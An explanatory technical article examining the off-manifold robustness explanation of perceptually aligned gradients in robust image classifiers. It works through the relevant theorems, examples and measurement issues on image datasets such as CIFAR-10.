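# Off-manifold robustness as an explanation of perceptually aligned classifier gradients

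## Input gradients, robust training and the data manifold

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel value. This vector has one entry per pixel value, so it can also be displayed as a picture. Under ordinary training, that picture looks like static. If the classifier has learned to resist small changes to its input, the picture often shows the outline of the bird or dog in the photograph. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

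The robust training objective has no term for making gradients legible, so the effect was surprising, and for several years it had no accepted explanation. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed one, which they call off-manifold robustness. They suggest that realistic images occupy a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and that robust training mostly removes a classifier's response to changes that lead off this surface. The remaining gradient then points along the surface, towards other realistic images.

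### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial perturbations

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with $d = 3072$. A neural network turns $x$ into one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

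Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss $\ell(f(x), y) = -\log f_y(x)$, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class $y$.

For a small change $u$ to the image, $f_i(x+u) \approx f_i(x) + \nabla_x f_i(x)^\top u$. Large entries of the gradient therefore mark the pixels to which the output responds most, and a change orthogonal to the gradient leaves the output where it was, to first order. Researchers differ over which output to differentiate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss; Srinivas and colleagues use the logits. The choice matters less than one might fear, because the gradients of the loss and of the probabilities are both linear combinations of the logit gradients. If all the logit gradients lie in some linear space, so do the others.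 (The converse fails: a component common to all the logits drops out of the softmax.)

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. "Small" means $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where the norm is usually the Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) or the largest change to any single pixel value ($\ell_\infty$).

Tsipras and colleagues give a toy problem that shows why such changes work and how training against them affects the gradient. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other features, say 10,000 of them, each have mean $0.04y$ and standard deviation 1. Each is a very weak predictor, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who shifts each weak feature by 0.08 against the label reverses the sign of that average, and accuracy falls below 1%. For a linear classifier,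 the input gradient is the weight vector, which here spreads evenly over the 10,000 weak features. Training against the adversary moves the weight to the one strong feature, which makes the gradient easy to read. Accuracy is then 95% with or without an attack, a few points lower than the original classifier's accuracy without one.

### Four ways to train for robustness

Srinivas and colleagues use all four of the training methods that recur in work on perceptual alignment. Each method has a parameter that controls how strongly it promotes robustness.

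Gradient-norm regularization adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$$

The smoothness penalty compares the output at $x$ with the output at a noisy copy of $x$:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \|f(x+u) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

For small noise the expectation is about $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$, so this is nearly gradient-norm regularization by another route.

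Randomized smoothing, in the sense that matters here, means training on noisy inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\, \ell(f(x+u), y)$$

Elsewhere the same name covers a further step at test time, when one averages the network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image.

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst one nearby:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

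Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in pixel space that raises the loss and projects the result back into the allowed ball around $x$. They then updated the weights on the resulting image. A few steps can be enough. Srinivas and colleagues took three steps of length $2\varepsilon/3$ on ImageNet-64x64, a downsampled version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

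To first order, the worst perturbation in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training shrinks gradients as well. The results are odd because none of the four formulas contains information about which directions in pixel space lead to realistic images and which to static.

### Three phenomena under one name

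Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The loss gradients of the robust networks followed edges and other relevant features of the image, while those of the ordinary networks had no pattern a person could see. They only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding similar gradients earlier, in digit and character networks trained with gradient regularization. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes plain gradient maps as noisy and cluttered, and those of robust models as often sharper and sparser.

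A legible gradient is also one that can be followed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures with a classifier and nothing else. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of a class $y$, drew a blurry seed $x_0$ from it, and moved the seed so as to lower the loss for that class:

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

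With a robust classifier this yields recognizable animals and objects. The ImageNet samples from Santurkar and colleagues even had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time: 259.0 against 233.1. That score deserves little weight because it rewards images that a separate classifier labels with confidence, and Santurkar and colleagues themselves note that their samples are in essence adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The samples did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images: 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. More tellingly, the classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate, so whatever its gradients contained was not a by-product of classifying well.

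The remaining phenomenon is older and came from people who were not studying robustness at all. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted cleaner maps of the pixels that matter to a classification. They noticed that the derivatives of a class score $S$ can swing sharply between two images that no human could tell apart, and so they averaged the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

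$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x S(x + u_i), \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image made the maps visibly sharper, with little further gain beyond 50 copies. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the averaged output, a SmoothGrad map estimates the gradient of a smoothed classifier. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise during training sharpened the maps, and that combining the two kinds of smoothing worked best. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye, as Tsipras and colleagues also had to do a year later.

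Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They repeated the synthesis experiments with an ImageNet network trained on noisy images and smoothed at test time, with no adversarial training. Changing an image along this network's gradient again added features of the target class, though often without global coherence. A synthesized solar dish, for example, came out as several overlapping ones. With heavier smoothing, the image tended to show a single object rather than scattered pieces of one. The result widened the question from adversarial training to robustness in general.

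Kaur and colleagues used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for image synthesis. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, applied it to how the gradient itself looks, and found that the link with robustness also holds in the other direction, since networks trained to have aligned gradients became more robust. Srinivas and colleagues use the term for all three phenomena, since each concerns the gradients of a robust or smoothed model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) uses the gradients of a robust classifier to steer an image generator. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses the input gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to correct a generator's samples.

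*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation that does not rely on the data manifold. It starts from the fact that training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations amounts to penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Such penalties are well known to push many entries to zero, which would account for the blank backgrounds in robust gradient maps. It is less clear how the argument would extend to Gaussian smoothing or $\ell_2$ training, which also produce aligned gradients but involve a different form of penalty. Sparsity alone also does not explain why the remaining nonzero entries resemble the object in the image.

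### The data manifold, pictured as a curve

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real images lie near a $k$-dimensional manifold in pixel space $\mathbb{R}^d$, with $k$ far smaller than $d$. A $k$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat $k$-dimensional space near each of its points. For example, if a sheet of paper stands for pixel space ($d = 2$), the data manifold could be a smooth curve drawn on it ($k = 1$), with every realistic image a point on the curve. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this concrete by taking a generative network that turns short codes into images and treating the set of all its outputs as the manifold.

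The tangent line at a point $x$ on the curve gives the directions in which one can move slightly and stay near the curve. On a $k$-dimensional manifold, this line becomes a $k$-dimensional tangent space. A projection matrix $P_x$ maps any vector to its part within the tangent space, and $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ maps it to the remainder. Directions orthogonal to the tangent space are called off-manifold, or normal, directions. In a photograph of a dog, turning the dog's head slightly is roughly a tangent change, while adding static is almost entirely a normal change.

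Suppose the tangent line at $x$ is horizontal and the classifier's gradient there is $(4, 3)$. The tangent part is $(4, 0)$ and the normal part is $(0, 3)$. The tangent fraction, which is the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient, is $4/5$. A random vector has a tangent fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the plane this is 0.71, so 0.8 would be unremarkable. It is only 0.20 when $d = 3072$ and $k = 128$, the dimension that Srinivas and colleagues use for the CIFAR-10 manifold.

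Now let two classes occupy different stretches of the curve, perhaps with some overlap. The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the input. If all classes are equally common, it is

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y = i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid y = j)}$$

The formula is well defined on the curve, but off the curve every density is zero and it gives 0/0. Training leaves an ordinary network's output similarly undetermined off the curve. The network can classify every point on the curve correctly while its output rises or falls steeply *across* the curve, because this steepness does not affect the loss on the training images. If the manifold account is right, this freedom is the most likely source of the noise in ordinary gradients.

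Srinivas and colleagues avoid the 0/0 by adding noise to the data, which blurs the curve into a band and gives every point on the sheet some density. The blurred density also has a usable score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which is the direction in which images of class $y$ become more probable fastest. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can estimate this score. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the estimate is $(D(x, \sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. The true Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs is unavailable, so Srinivas and colleagues compare a network's gradients with the score instead.

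### The hypothesis as three claims

With these terms the explanation comes apart into a chain:

1. Robust training lowers a classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, relative to its sensitivity to changes along the manifold.
2. A classifier with low off-manifold sensitivity has input gradients that lie close to the tangent space.
3. Gradients that lie close to the tangent space look meaningful to people.

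For small noise, one can prove geometrically that low sensitivity off the manifold makes gradients tangent to it, provided "low" means a small share of the total response. The effect of robust training on a real network is an empirical question, and Srinivas and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous derivation of it. Whether tangent gradients look meaningful depends on people as well as geometry, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Zaher and colleagues point to adversarial examples on the manifold, where a change keeps an image realistic but still alters the classifier's answer for no reason a person would accept. Srinivas and colleagues tie perceptual alignment to the narrower signal manifold, along which only the part of the image that carries information about the label varies.

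## The equivalence of off-manifold robustness and tangent gradients

Srinivas and colleagues define low off-manifold sensitivity and tangent gradients, then prove the two equivalent in a few lines of linear algebra, so the link needs no experiment. It is harder to say how low the sensitivity must be for the result to be of any interest, and the standard differs greatly between the paper's definition and its experiment.

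### Two definitions

Take an image $x$ on the data manifold, and let $f$ be a single number that the classifier returns for it, such as the logit of one class. Draw a random noise vector $u$ in pixel space and split it into its tangent part $u_{\text{on}} = P_x u$ and its off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$. Srinivas and colleagues call $f$ $\rho$-off-manifold robust at $x$ (their Definition 1) if

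$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2} \le \rho$$

The denominator is the average squared change in the output when one adds the whole noise vector to the image. The numerator is the same average when one adds only the off-manifold part. A classifier cannot do well on this ratio merely by being unresponsive, because halving $f$ everywhere divides both averages by four and leaves the ratio unchanged.

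Definition 2 has no noise in it. Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ and $g_{\text{on}} = P_x g$ for its tangent part. The gradient is $\rho$-on-manifold aligned if

$$\frac{\|g - g_{\text{on}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} \le \rho$$

Subtracting the tangent part of the gradient leaves the off-manifold part, so this ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For example, if the gradient is $(4, 3)$ and the tangent line is horizontal, the ratio is $3^2/(4^2 + 3^2) = 9/25 = 0.36$.

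Srinivas and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for normal noise $u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, in the limit $\sigma \to 0$, a function satisfies the first definition if and only if it satisfies the second, with the same $\rho$.

### The proof

The gradient $g$ is the sum of $g_{\text{on}} = P_x g$ and $g_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp g$. These are orthogonal, so $\|g\|^2 = \|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$, and the ratio in Definition 2 is $\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2 / \|g\|^2$.

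Next, write these squared lengths as averages over noise. The entries of $u$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so $\mathbb{E}(uu^\top) = \sigma^2 I$, and for any fixed vector $v$

$$\mathbb{E}\,(v^\top u)^2 = v^\top\, \mathbb{E}(uu^\top)\, v = \sigma^2 \|v\|^2$$

Setting $v = g$ gives $\mathbb{E}(g^\top u)^2 = \sigma^2\|g\|^2$. For the off-manifold noise, one can move the projection from the noise to the gradient: $g^\top u_{\text{off}} = g^\top P_x^\perp u = g_{\text{off}}^\top u$. Its average square is therefore $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sigma^2$:

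$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u)^2}$$

So far everything is exact, for noise of any size. The approximation enters when the real change in the output replaces the dot product. To first order,

$$f(x+u) - f(x) = g^\top u + R(u)$$

where the remainder $R(u)$ shrinks faster than $\|u\|$. The average squared change is then $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$ plus terms that vanish faster than $\sigma^2$, and likewise for $u_{\text{off}}$ with $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. As $\sigma$ goes to zero these extra terms drop out, and the ratio in Definition 1 converges to the ratio in Definition 2. A bound on one is a bound on the other, which proves the theorem.

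The proof requires $f$ to be differentiable at $x$ with a nonzero gradient, and to grow slowly enough that rare, very large noise vectors don't dominate the average. The logits and probabilities of ordinary networks satisfy this growth condition.

The theorem also needs the noise to be equally strong in every direction, although Definition 1 allows any noise distribution. If the noise in the plane has twice the standard deviation across the tangent line that it has along it, the same gradient $(4, 3)$ produces a ratio of $36/52 = 0.69$ instead of 0.36. The noise need not be Gaussian. Noise of fixed length in a uniformly random direction would work just as well, because the algebra uses only $\mathbb{E}(uu^\top)$.

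### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that off-manifold robustness and tangent gradients are the same property when the noise is small. A researcher can therefore test for it either by perturbing images to estimate the ratio in Definition 1 or by computing gradients. For the same reason, a low ratio is not independent evidence that the gradients are tangent.

The theorem holds for any differentiable $f$, including a network with random weights, and leaves open whether a given training method produces a small $\rho$. High accuracy alone does not guarantee a small $\rho$. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) construct a problem on which a classifier makes no errors, but its gradient is orthogonal to the tangent space at almost half of all points.

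The proof also does not use the fact that $P_x$ projects onto the directions in which realistic images vary. It holds for any $k$-dimensional subspace, even one drawn at random. The theorem therefore cannot help decide which manifold matters for perceptual alignment.

A further limit is that a small $\rho$ for every logit does not guarantee a small $\rho$ for the difference between two logits, which decides between their classes. Suppose the tangent line is horizontal and two logits have gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Each gradient has less than 1% of its squared length off the manifold, but their difference, $(0, 2)$, lies entirely off it. If both gradients were exactly tangent, their difference would be too.

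### Larger noise

Srinivas and colleagues note that extending the theorem to larger noise would require assumptions about the manifold's curvature. For example, let the data manifold be a circle of radius $r$ in the plane, and let $f(x)$ be the angle of $x$ as seen from the centre. The gradient of $f$ is tangent to the circle at every point, so $\rho = 0$. Moving $x$ straight inwards is an off-manifold perturbation. The angle stays the same until the perturbed point passes the centre, where it jumps by 180 degrees. At a distance of $2r$, the point is back on the manifold, on the opposite side. If points on the circle were photographs, noise that looked like static when small would turn one photograph into another when large enough.

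This problem can begin at a distance from the manifold that geometers call its reach. In *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) define the reach as the largest number $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. For the circle, $\tau = r$. They prove that a small reach is caused by either a tight bend or a bottleneck, where two separate stretches of the manifold pass close to each other.

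The reach gives a definite limit on off-manifold noise. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) quotes a theorem of the mathematician Herbert Federer, by which any point $y$ on the manifold satisfies

$$\text{dist}(y - x,\ \text{tangent space at } x) \le \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2\tau}$$

Suppose an off-manifold perturbation $u$ takes $x$ to another point $y = x + u$ on the manifold. Since $u$ is orthogonal to the tangent space at $x$, its distance from that space is $\|u\|$. Then $\|u\| \le \|u\|^2/(2\tau)$, so $\|u\| \ge 2\tau$. Off-manifold noise shorter than twice the reach therefore never reaches another point of the manifold, although noise of length $\tau$ or more may end up nearer to another image than to the original.

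Tangent noise has the opposite problem, because a straight step along the tangent line leaves a curved manifold. On a circle of radius 10, a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.05 from the circle, but a step of length 10 ends 4.1 from it, which is too far to count as an "on-manifold" perturbation.

Noise that looks faint at each pixel can still be long compared with the reach. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value, its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is $55\sigma$ for a CIFAR-10 image.

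Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be "quite smooth", which bears on how large their reach is, and cite *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017). Shao and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it, on photographs of celebrities' faces and of house numbers. They then compared the shortest paths along the generated surface with the paths produced by moving in a straight line between two codes. On an artificial saddle-shaped surface, the shortest path was about 35% shorter. The difference was much smaller on the image surfaces, and a separate test of whether the distances along the surface could arise in flat space also indicated curvature close to zero.

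This supports less than it seems to because, as Shao and colleagues point out, a surface can have zero curvature in their sense and still be highly nonlinear. A sheet of paper rolled like a Swiss roll keeps all its internal distances, so its measured curvature is zero. But if neighbouring layers are a millimetre apart, the reach is at most half a millimetre. Their measurements concern distances *within* the surface, but the reach depends on how the surface sits in pixel space. They also studied only one type of network and two datasets, and they call for further tests. Aamari and colleagues propose an estimator of the reach, which is the smallest value of $\|y-x\|^2/(2\,\text{dist})$ over pairs of sample points, where "dist" is the distance in Federer's bound. On a finite sample it can only overestimate the reach, but even an overestimate would put an upper limit on the noise levels at which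 the distinction between on- and off-manifold noise makes sense. Neither Srinivas and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues report such an estimate.

Curvature of the manifold is also only half of the story. What decides whether the two ratios still agree at a given noise level is the remainder $R(u)$, which depends on how fast the *classifier's* gradient changes. If $f$ is linear, the ratios agree for noise of any size, however curved the manifold. In the other direction, take a perfectly flat manifold, the horizontal axis of the plane, and let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2$. At the origin the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which is exactly tangent. Yet the ratio in Definition 1 is

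$$\frac{3\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4} = \frac{3\sigma^2}{1 + 3\sigma^2}$$

The ratio is 0.03 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $\sigma = 1$. CIFAR-10 has 2,944 off-manifold directions when $k = 128$, and with a squared term for each, the ratio reaches one half at $\sigma \approx 0.0003$. Real networks need not behave this badly, but the example shows that a tangent gradient at $x$ guarantees little about robustness to noticeable noise unless the gradient stays roughly constant over the region the noise covers.

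### From ρ to the tangent fraction

Bordt and colleagues measure alignment by the tangent fraction, $\|g_{\text{on}}\|/\|g\|$. By Pythagoras, its square and the ratio in Definition 2 sum to 1, so a $\rho$-aligned gradient has a tangent fraction of at least $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, with equality when the ratio equals $\rho$. Because of the square root, the tangent fraction can be high even when much of the gradient is off the manifold. It is 0.71 for a gradient with half of its squared length off the manifold, and 0.95 for one with a tenth off the manifold. *Persistent Classification* (2024) uses the reciprocal, the length of the gradient divided by the length of its projection, which is 1 for a tangent gradient and grows without limit as the gradient becomes orthogonal to the manifold.

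These numbers are hard to interpret without the random baseline of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. On average, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over the $d$ directions of pixel space, $k$ of which are tangent, so the expected tangent share of the squared length is $k/d$. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives the theorem for a fixed unit vector and a random subspace, which is equivalent by symmetry. The probability of a sizeable deviation from the baseline is exponentially small in $k$.

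On CIFAR-10, where the baseline is 0.20, the tangent share is $128/3072 \approx 0.042$, so a random gradient has a $\rho$ of about 0.96. The standard deviation of the tangent share is only about half a percentage point, so a measured tangent fraction of 0.25 would be clear evidence of *some* relation between the gradient and the manifold, even though 94% of the gradient's squared length would still be off the manifold.

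The baseline depends on $k$ and $d$. Bordt and colleagues generated a handwritten-digit dataset from codes of 10 numbers at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a baseline of about 0.1. Enlarging the same images to 256 by 256 pixels lowers it to 0.012. They also require $k$ to be far smaller than $d$. If $k = d$, every direction is tangent, so every vector has a tangent fraction of 1 and the measure is useless. This requirement rules out some of the best image generators, because their codes are about as long as the images.

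Against this baseline, Definition 1 looks rather weak on its own. It sets no threshold for $\rho$, and a classifier whose gradient is random noise satisfies it with $\rho = 0.96$. Srinivas and colleagues remark that the definition can be read as comparing off-manifold with on-manifold robustness, with a factor of $\rho/(1-\rho)$. This follows from the proof, since for small noise the off-manifold and on-manifold responses add up to the total response. But the factor is below 1 only when $\rho$ is below one half. For a random gradient it is 23, so the off-manifold part of the noise moves the output far more than the tangent part.

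### Noise of equal length is a different test

To measure the robustness of their CIFAR-10 networks, Srinivas and colleagues draw a random vector, project it onto either the estimated tangent space or its orthogonal complement, and record how much this perturbation changes the output. They describe the perturbation as having a fixed Euclidean length, so the on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations are presumably equally long.

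In Definition 1, a single noise vector is split into a tangent part and an off-manifold part. With $k = 128$, the tangent part has length about $11\sigma$ and the off-manifold part about $54\sigma$, so rescaling them to the same length measures something different from what Definition 1 describes.

The difference is easy to derive. Let $v$ be a perturbation of length $r$ in a uniformly random direction within the $k$-dimensional tangent space. Its squared length spreads evenly over $k$ directions, so $\mathbb{E}(vv^\top) = (r^2/k)\,P_x$. An off-manifold perturbation $w$ of the same length spreads its squared length over $d-k$ directions. For small $r$ the average squared changes in the output are therefore

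$$\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top v)^2 = r^2\,\frac{\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,(g^\top w)^2 = r^2\,\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{d-k}$$

The equal-length test compares the average sensitivity *per direction*, while Definition 1 compares the totals. In the equal-length test, the on- and off-manifold sensitivities are equal when $\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2/\|g\|^2 = k/d$, or about 4% for CIFAR-10, which is exactly the random baseline. Greater robustness off the manifold than on it in this test therefore only shows that a classifier's gradient is more tangent to the manifold than random noise would be.

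A made-up example shows the conflict. In three-dimensional space, let the manifold have the single tangent direction $e_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and let the gradient be $g = (3, 0, 4)$. The tangent part has squared length 9 and the off-manifold part 16. For perturbations of equal length, the on-manifold sensitivity is $9/1 = 9$ and the off-manifold sensitivity is $16/2 = 8$, so the classifier seems more robust off the manifold. Yet 64% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold, and by Definition 1 the off-manifold response is larger, at 16 against 9.

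With only three dimensions the gap between the tests is small. In pixel space it is wide, as the same formulas show for $k = 128$ and $d = 3072$:

| Tangent share of squared length | Tangent fraction | $\rho$ | Off/on ratio of squared responses, one noise vector split | Off/on ratio of typical responses, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (random) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 23 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.42 |
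| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the square root of the ratio of average squares because Srinivas and colleagues record the unsquared length of the change in the output vector. They also use all the classes at once, but for small noise this only adds up the squared responses of the classes, so the algebra is the same. The size of the gap between their curves therefore matters. The off-manifold curve has to fall to about a fifth of the on-manifold curve before half of the squared gradient is tangent, and to about a fourteenth before nine tenths of it is. The point where the curves cross, which Srinivas and colleagues take as the onset of relative off-manifold robustness, corresponds to the first row of the table.

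Perceptual alignment depends on the total off-manifold sensitivity, because a gradient map displays the whole gradient. Off-manifold sensitivity that is low in each of 2,944 directions can still add up to most of what the viewer sees. The equal-length test does show whether a random step off the manifold disturbs the classifier more than a random step of the same length along it, and most people would probably understand "more robust off the manifold" that way.

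The ambiguity persists in later work. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that models with perceptually aligned gradients must be more robust off the data manifold than on it. This requires a tangent fraction above 0.71 under Definition 1, but under the equal-length test anything above 0.20 is enough on CIFAR-10.

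## Which manifold: the Bayes-optimal classifier and the signal in an image

Theorem 1 does not specify which manifold matters for perceptual alignment. Srinivas and colleagues try to identify it from the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and their Theorem 2 states that these gradients lie on the signal manifold. The first of the proof's three steps is correct, but each of the other two needs an extra condition that is doubtful for photographs.

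### Extending the classifier beyond the manifold

The formula for the Bayes-optimal classifier gives 0/0 at points off the data manifold. These points make up almost all of pixel space, because a $k$-dimensional surface has no volume in $d$ dimensions, and a photograph with any random noise added is almost certainly one of them. The formula also doesn't determine the gradient at points on the manifold, because a gradient depends on the function's values in all directions around a point, including directions that leave the manifold.

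For example, let the manifold be the horizontal axis of the plane, and let $g(x_1)$ be the correct log-odds between two classes (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). Then $g(x_1) + 1000\,x_2$ is just as correct, since $x_2 = 0$ for all data. Moving off the manifold by changing $x_2$ has no effect on the first function but a large effect on the second. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly notes that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples if the data do not fill the input domain. Whether a Bayes-optimal classifier is off-manifold robust therefore depends on how it is defined off the manifold.

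Srinivas and colleagues settle this with the noise they add to the data. If the noise is Gaussian, the density of class $y$ becomes

$$p_\sigma(x \mid y) = \int p(x' \mid y)\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, x', \sigma^2 I)\, dx'$$

The density $p_\sigma$ is positive everywhere, so applying the Bayes formula to it gives a single classifier on all of pixel space, the best one for guessing the class of a noisy image. This classifier is a sensible ideal for robust training because it is the function that minimizes the randomized smoothing loss.

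Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that other perturbed distributions are possible and choose this one for convenience. The choice affects the result because the theorem requires the same noise for every class. If cat photographs received more noise than dog photographs, an image's distance from the manifold would be evidence for "cat", and the log-odds would have a gradient pointing straight off the manifold.

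### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues split an image with a binary mask $m(x)$, which has a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to drop. The kept part is $x \odot m(x)$ and the rest is $x \odot (1 - m(x))$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Their Definition 3 allows a mask only if the rest has the same distribution for every class:

$$p(x \odot (1-m) \mid y) = p(x \odot (1-m))$$

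A mask that keeps every pixel passes this test trivially, because nothing is left over. The definition therefore selects the sparsest mask that passes, $m^*$, which keeps the fewest pixels on average. The signal is the part of the image that $m^*$ keeps, and the distractor is the rest.

The paper's example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs. If cats and dogs appear equally often on each background, such as a sofa or a lawn, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. If dogs appear on lawns more often than cats do, the lawn becomes part of the signal.

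The signal that Definition 3 selects is only loosely "the animal", though the difference matters little in practice. Cutting a dog out along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, and the shape of the hole reveals the class. The mask would have to cover a region whose shape is the same for both classes, such as a box large enough for either animal, and the signal would then include some background.

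Some datasets can't be usefully split into signal and distractor. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the background is always zero, so there is no distractor. When the classes are many and varied, the background is informative too. Srinivas and colleagues imagine a dataset that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, where no set of pixels is independent of the label. In both cases the signal manifold is the data manifold, and they concede that even the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients would not highlight any particular part of the image. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is probably such a dataset, although they use it for part of their evidence. They suggest that defining signal and distractor by subspaces instead of pixels might work better, but leave this to future work.

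### The proof of Theorem 2

Write $\psi_j(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=j)$ for the score of class $j$. The proof begins by taking the logarithm of the Bayes formula and differentiating it:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \psi_i(x) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\, \psi_j(x)$$

The sum comes from the denominator. The gradient of $\log \sum_j p(x \mid y=j)$ is $\sum_j \nabla_x p(x \mid y=j)$ divided by $\sum_j p(x \mid y=j)$, and each $\nabla_x p(x \mid y=j)$ equals $p(x \mid y=j)\,\psi_j(x)$. After the division, each $\psi_j(x)$ is weighted by the probability of class $j$ given $x$. The formula assumes equally common classes, but the result has the same form without that assumption, because class frequencies do not depend on $x$ and only change the probabilities in the sum.

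Srinivas and colleagues claim that every $\psi_j$ is tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class distributions define the manifold. The classifier's gradient is a linear combination of these scores, so it would be tangent too.

Finally they apply the mask. The distractor has the same distribution for every class, so they take the distractor part of the score, $\psi_j \odot (1-m^*)$, to be one vector $\delta(x)$ for all $j$. The class probabilities sum to 1, which gives

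$$\delta(x) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\, \delta(x) = 0$$

The gradient is then tangent to the data manifold and zero on all distractor pixels. By Theorem 1, the Bayes-optimal classifier is also relatively off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

One can rearrange the formula so that only differences between scores appear:

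$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\,\bigl(\psi_i(x) - \psi_j(x)\bigr)$$

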